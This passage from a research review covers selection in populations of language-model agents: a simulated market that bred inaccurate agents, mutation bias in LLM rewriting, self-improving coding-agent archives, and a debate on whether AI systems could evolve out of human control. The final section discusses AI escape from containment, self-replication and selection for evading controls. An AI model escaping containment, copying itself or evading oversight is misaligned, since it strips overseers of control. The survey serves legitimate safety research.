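| Members of different ancestry behave alike | DvD, MAP-Elites or Dominated Novelty Search | Fitness sharing based on weights |
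| A stored lucky score keeps producing offspring | Removal by age, or fresh scoring | MAP-Elites without fresh scoring |
| Every lineage is stuck on the same poor solution | New founders, or extinction followed by regrowth | Migration, since every island has the same solution |
| Learning rates have all fallen too low | Groups with different selection intervals | Scores that reward different behaviour |
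| Members learn poorly from shared data | Separate data, or CERL | Anything that makes members more different |

Islands are the easiest method to add to an existing run because they need no descriptor and no extra evaluations. Determinant-based methods suit small populations, where a single duplicate wastes a large share of the compute. A full map is worth the extra compute mainly when its varied agents will be used later, as with the damaged robot, or when selecting on fitness alone is known to lead to a dead end on the task.

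## Selection among language-model agents

The members of a neural-network population usually start with different random weights, and training or noise then adds further differences. Populations of language-model agents often have neither source of variety. In most of them, every member calls the same fixed model, and the whole population often starts from one prompt or one program. Population-Based Post-Training is an exception because it changes the members' weights.

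The selection program uses a language model to rewrite prompts because random noise would turn them into gibberish. The rewritten prompts nearly always work, but the changes are limited to what the model tends to write.

### A market that removes bankrupt agents

In the simulated market of Pilgrim and colleagues, each run has 20 agents and lasts 25 rounds. The founders' prompts are rewordings of a single two-sentence instruction to answer arithmetic questions. In every round, all the agents get the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), with new numbers each time. Each agent starts with 1,000 units of money and earns 100 for any answer, right or wrong. Costs depend on the market:

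- The accuracy market fines an agent 500 units for a wrong answer.
- The token market charges one unit for each token the agent writes, a token being a word or part of a word. Wrong answers cost nothing.

An agent whose balance falls below zero leaves the market. To replace it, the program randomly picks one of the five survivors with the highest profit per round, and the model rewrites that survivor's prompt for the new agent, which also starts with 1,000 units. The agents never learn the payment rules, get no feedback and remember nothing between rounds, so they can't plan to exploit the market.

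At the start, the average agent lost units at about the same rate in both markets. The founders got 37% of answers right, so in the accuracy market the average agent lost 500 × 0.63 − 100 = 215 units a round and could last about five rounds. In the token market, the average agent wrote 309 tokens per answer and lost 209 units a round. To break even, an agent needed 80% accuracy in the first market or answers of at most 100 tokens in the second.

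The control with random removals, which Pilgrim and colleagues call the neutral condition, has no payments or costs. The table shows averages over ten runs per condition.

| | Accuracy market | Token market | Neutral condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, first → last round | 37% → 94% | 37% → 10% | 38% → 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first → last round | 312 → 443 | 309 → 160 | 310 → 383 |
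| Agents replaced per round | 0.74 | 1.99 | 2 |
| Founding lineages left | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Share of the largest lineage | 47% | 93% | 32% |

Accuracy collapsed in the token market although no rule there rewarded or punished it. The model multiplies large numbers more reliably when it writes out the steps, so an agent that saves tokens by skipping them usually guesses wrong. Token use and accuracy correlated at 0.82 across all 1,751 agents. The correlation was nearly as strong in the neutral condition, so it comes from the model and not from selection. Animal breeders see the same effect when selecting for one trait also changes another linked to it.

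The evolved prompts are easy to read. Late prompts in the token market include "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory", while those in the accuracy market include "Double-check your calculations".

The neutral condition tests whether rewriting alone caused these changes. If the model tended to shorten prompts or discourage showing working, accuracy would have fallen there too. It rose instead, so selection must have caused the collapse. The effect of selection is less clear in the accuracy market, where final accuracy was significantly higher than in the neutral condition (p = 0.04), but about half of the 57-point rise also appeared without selection. The rise in token use can't be attributed to selection, because the difference from the neutral condition was not significant. The neutral condition's own changes were not significant either, but Pilgrim and colleagues don't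 rule out that the model tends to write prompts that encourage longer answers.

The neutral condition replaced almost exactly as many agents as the token market but kept about five times as many founding lineages, which suggests that turnover alone did not cause the token market's loss of lineages. In eight of the ten token-market runs, the final population descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral condition. The accuracy market replaced far fewer agents. If it had removed agents and chosen parents at random, drift would have left about ten lineages, so selection probably eliminated about half of those.

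Losing these lineages matters less than losing separately trained networks, because the founders had identical weights and their instructions differed only in wording. The loss still matters in the token market, where the surviving lineage no longer wrote out its working.

The design shows that this kind of selection can happen but doesn't measure how common it is. Pilgrim and colleagues used one model and one type of question, and they used a pilot to adjust the mutation instruction, the population size and the number of rounds. Their agents didn't trade or communicate. The simulated market also keeps paying for answers that are wrong nine times out of ten, whereas a customer who checked them would not. The researchers expect poor agents to do worse where somebody verifies the work, but point out that in some fields nobody can or does.

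### Mutation by a language model

Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, studied the bias of a language model's rewriting directly, by removing selection altogether. They gave a model a short program, asked for a changed version, accepted it if it was valid, and asked again, 300 times in a row. The programs steer an agent around a grid, in a small language built for the purpose. For example,

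`IF(IS_WALL(FORWARD), TURN_LEFT, MOVE_FORWARD)`

makes the agent turn left if there is a wall ahead and otherwise move forward. To tell a new structure from a change of detail, the researchers also reduced each program to a skeleton, here `IF(PRED(DIR), ACTION, ACTION)`. Swapping "left" for "right" gives a new program with the same skeleton.

The experiment used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and tried 50 wordings of the instruction on three starting programs, which made 150 chains of 300 steps each. In 87% of the chains, the program went through fewer than 20 skeletons, so more than 93% of the changes returned to a skeleton that had already appeared. Many chains ended up alternating between two programs. By comparison, classical mutation, which replaces a random part of the program with a randomly generated one, produced about 270 programs and 143 skeletons per chain.

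The wording of the instruction had a large and unpredictable effect. The table shows average results for four wordings, with 30 chains per wording, all starting from the same program.

| Instruction | Different programs | Different skeletons |
|---|---|---|
| "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications." | 269 | 140 |
| "Create a program with minor but meaningful modifications." | 52 | 6 |
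| "Produce a program that has been slightly restructured." | 44 | 16 |
| "Generate a program with a small mutation applied." | 52 | 1.7 |

A model that keeps the structure when asked for a small change is following the instruction. Small changes could still add up to something quite different over 300 steps, but here they mostly did not. The comparison with classical mutation isn't entirely fair, because replacing a random part can change most of a program at once.

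The variety of programs also depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs, all with the same skeleton, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning on produced up to 301 programs with 225 skeletons. Models explored more with reasoning on than without it, but the researchers ran only one chain for each combination of model and instruction. They also measured only the programs' text, and programs with the same skeleton can behave very differently. A language model may also write more varied programs in an ordinary programming language.

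Gaussian noise doesn't steer a network's weights towards any particular values, so without selection, networks drift ever further apart. A language model used for mutation can pull the whole population towards the same few forms, even across lineages. This bias can be useful if good solutions resemble what the model tends to write. Gurkan and colleagues recommend testing a mutation instruction without selection before using it, since similar wordings can behave very differently.

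### Different candidates built on the same idea

A population can also look varied while every member uses the same approach. *An Important Bottleneck in LLM Optimizers* (Ran, Jia and colleagues, 2026) calls this principle-level collapse. In the systems it studies, a language model proposes solutions, a program scores them, and the results guide the model's next proposals. The members are solutions rather than agents, but selection by score works in much the same way.

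One of the three tasks was to write fast code for a graphics processor. A principle here is a general plan, such as splitting the data into blocks, processing them in parallel and merging the results. Dozens of programs can follow one plan and differ only in the size of the blocks. To count the plans in use, Ran and colleagues calculate an effective number,

N = exp(−Σ p ln p)

where p is the share of the best solutions that follow each plan. If 50 solutions split evenly between two plans, N is 2. If 49 follow one plan and one follows the other, N is only 1.1.

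A small N may just mean that the search has found the best plan. The researchers therefore diagnose a harmful collapse only when N is small, the result is well below a known good solution, and the search has made little progress for a long period with much of the budget remaining. All three signs were present in 55.3% of 161 runs. Another 23.0% showed weaker evidence of collapse.

On the graphics-processor task, four language models each worked on four problems, five times per problem. In 64 of these 80 runs, the ten fastest programs at the end had an effective number of plans of two or less, and the fastest still took at least twice as long as code written by experts. The average effective number was barely above 1. But the program text stayed fairly varied for three of the four models, so an engineer monitoring only the code would have missed the loss of diversity in plans.

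The records suggest how this happens. The first program to follow a new plan is usually slower than a polished program that follows the old one, and the search then spends few further attempts on the new plan. Even the experts' plan almost always started out behind. Ran and colleagues describe this as an association, not a proven cause, but greedy selection can keep a robot from learning to use its second leg in the same way.

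On another task, designing molecules, the researchers tried the usual ways of adding variety. They made the model's output more random, let it search the web, or had two models propose together. Evidence of collapse remained in 73.8% of 65 runs. When they told the model which idea lay behind a known good molecule, the average best score rose from 4.00 to 4.70 with DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 3.98 to 4.49 with Claude Sonnet 5, but did not improve with GPT-5.4 or Qwen. On the graphics-processor task, naming the experts' plan partway through helped in 13 of 41 runs and hurt in nine.

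The molecule results are weaker evidence than the code results. The reference molecule, which scored 4.70, was the best from 100 runs of ExLLM, one of the systems under test, and a single run can fall well short of the best of 100 without being unusually trapped. The researchers also set the cut-offs for each sign of collapse themselves. One result supports their diagnosis. It showed no collapse in a small network problem where they could check every possible answer and the searches had come within about 5% of the best one.

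Using several models as mutators can help when the search also protects the variety they supply. In *DEI*, Donaghy and Rastogi (2026) evolved programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to crash one another inside a simulated computer. They used MAP-Elites, a quality-diversity method that keeps a map of the best program for each kind of behaviour. Four machines, each with its own map, shared their best programs after every round.

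The four machines' combined maps filled 59.0% of the cells when all used the same model and 80.6% when each used a different one. A single machine with the same total number of model calls filled 63.0%, so extra machines alone did not help. The mixed group's best programs did only slightly better against programs written by people, and the study covers only one game. But the result fits the molecule experiments, where two models proposing together still ended with a narrow selection because the searches chose survivors by score and so kept little of the extra variety.

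### Archives of coding agents

Evolution can also change the program around the model. In 2007 Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel Machine, a theoretical system that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are not feasible for real software. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test.

Their system starts from one coding agent, which consists of a fixed language model, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. It then repeats four steps:

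1. Pick a parent from the archive of all working agents so far.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results and proposes an improvement to itself.
3. The parent writes the improvement into a copy of its code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The program tests the new agent on coding tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

The archive never removes a working agent, and every agent in it keeps some chance of becoming a parent, so a poor score can't end a lineage. That chance rises with an agent's score and falls with the number of children it already has. As a simplified example, suppose each agent's chance were proportional to its score divided by one more than its number of children. An agent that solves 50% of the tasks and has four children would get a weight of 10, while an agent that solves 20% and has none would get a weight of 20.

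Zhang and colleagues ran the loop for 80 rounds, each producing one agent. The share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a multi-language coding benchmark. The agents used language models from 2024 and early 2025, so the gains matter more than the absolute scores. The evolved agents could edit single lines instead of whole files, make several attempts, and have a model choose the best.

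The Polyglot result also shows how noisy scores overstate a winner's performance. The best agent solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks that guided the search but 30.7% of the full benchmark, while the starting agent solved about 14% of each. The best agent still improved on the starting agent on the full benchmark, but by about a third less.

Two comparison versions each left out one part of the method. In the first, the starting agent wrote all the changes, so the agent making the changes never improved, and gains came early and then tapered off. The second kept no archive and always modified the latest working agent, so one bad change made later improvements harder. In the full version, the line of descent that led to the best SWE-bench agent included two agents that scored below their parents. A rule that kept only the leaders might have ended that line at either point.

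Improvements to the program also carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19.0% of a SWE-bench sample and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. With o3-mini, the score rose from 23.0% to 33.0%. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that is better at coding is also better at improving its own code. Other systems rely on this assumption more heavily. For example, *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes SICA, in which the agent with the best benchmark result makes the next change. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) challenge the assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, where they found that an agent's benchmark score does not always match its potential for self-improvement, so the highest-scoring agent may not have the best descendants.

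To fix this, they judge an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. The two agents below are invented.

| Agent | Own score | Children's scores | Children's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 42%, 44%, 40% | 42% |
| B | 41% | 48%, 55%, 53% | 52% |

Selection by score would keep building on A, while selection by descendants would switch to B. Luck can produce part of this pattern. If an agent solves half of 60 tasks, its score has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. The descendants' results are less affected by luck because they come from many more tests. They also show whether the agent's code is a good base for further changes, which its own score doesn't measure.

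The drawback is that a new agent has no descendants, so the program has to run tests to estimate the value of its clade. Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a program that knew the true value could reproduce the choices of a Gödel Machine. Using estimates, their system beat earlier self-improving agents on SWE-bench and Polyglot and used fewer processor hours. They evolved one agent with the small model GPT-5-mini and then ran it with the larger GPT-5. It matched the best officially checked agents designed by people on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of tasks.

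### Will selection arise without a designer?

In all these experiments, researchers wrote the loop that copied and removed members. Companies and users also drop agents that fail and copy those that succeed. Researchers disagree about whether this could become uncontrolled evolution.

According to Pilgrim and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI systems in the wild will eventually meet Lewontin's three conditions for evolution. He expects competition to favour selfish systems, which would spread whether or not they serve people.

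Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI* (2026), distinguish two situations. In a "breeder" scenario, people choose the fitness criteria and control reproduction. In an "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises by itself in an open environment. They think AI is moving towards the second, and give three main reasons:

- *Nobody controls all the copying.* Anyone can copy and modify a model with public weights or an agent template. A company may select for obedient systems, while a platform selects for attention and an attacker for the ability to do damage.
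- *The selected trait can weaken control.* Farmers breed animals for milk or fur, which doesn't make the animals harder to manage. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, the very advantage that lets people stay in control.
- *Imperfect controls select for evasion.* Antibiotics favour resistant bacteria, and partial containment of AI would favour whichever systems escape it.

They therefore want the reproduction of AI systems to stay under central human control. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, one of the institutes behind the paper, says this control must be "absolute and complete".

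The philosopher Maarten Boudry disagrees about how close the danger is. *The Selfish Machine* (2025), his earlier reply to Hendrycks with Simon Friederich, accepts that AI systems reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger. But in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he compares today's systems to domesticated animals. Thousands of farmers with different tastes bred dogs and crops without a central plan, and he thinks users and companies with conflicting aims are shaping AI in the same way. When a platform selects for attention-grabbing systems, he attributes the harm to what people want, not to blind evolution. He also counts the Darwin Gödel Machine as domestication, because people chose the benchmarks that determine which agents have offspring.

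He also rejects the argument that greater ability leads to loss of control. Chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster and are no harder to control. In his view, a drive for self-preservation has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

In July 2026 the two sides continued the argument in PNAS. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answered that breeders can judge complex AI systems only by their behaviour, so testing may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being told to, or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They accepted that this copying did not result from evolution, but said it makes uncontrolled evolution possible. They argued for acting before scientists are certain, because the worst outcome is the collapse of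 human society.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that dog breeders also judged animals by behaviour and appearance for millennia, without knowing any genetics. The comparison is weaker for rare failures, since one badly bred dog does limited harm. Boudry adds that precaution does harm when it blocks a useful technology, and gives opposition to nuclear power as an example. If some systems escaped, he expects a long contest with no permanent winner, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. He still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

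A reader of that essay objected that OpenAI's agents had already broken out of a test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face. Such an escape shows that containment can fail, which supports Müller and colleagues' view on control. It would lead to evolution only if the escaped agents made copies that differed, passed on their differences and spread at different rates.

The simulated market is a breeder scenario because people set its rules and ran its copying program, and an owner who noticed the wrong answers could have changed the prices. But selection still produced a harmful trait that nobody had chosen, in agents that had no goal of producing it. People can therefore control reproduction without controlling everything that selection changes.

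Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that would examine whether the whole system around a model can evolve, as well as whether the model itself is capable, biased or deceptive.
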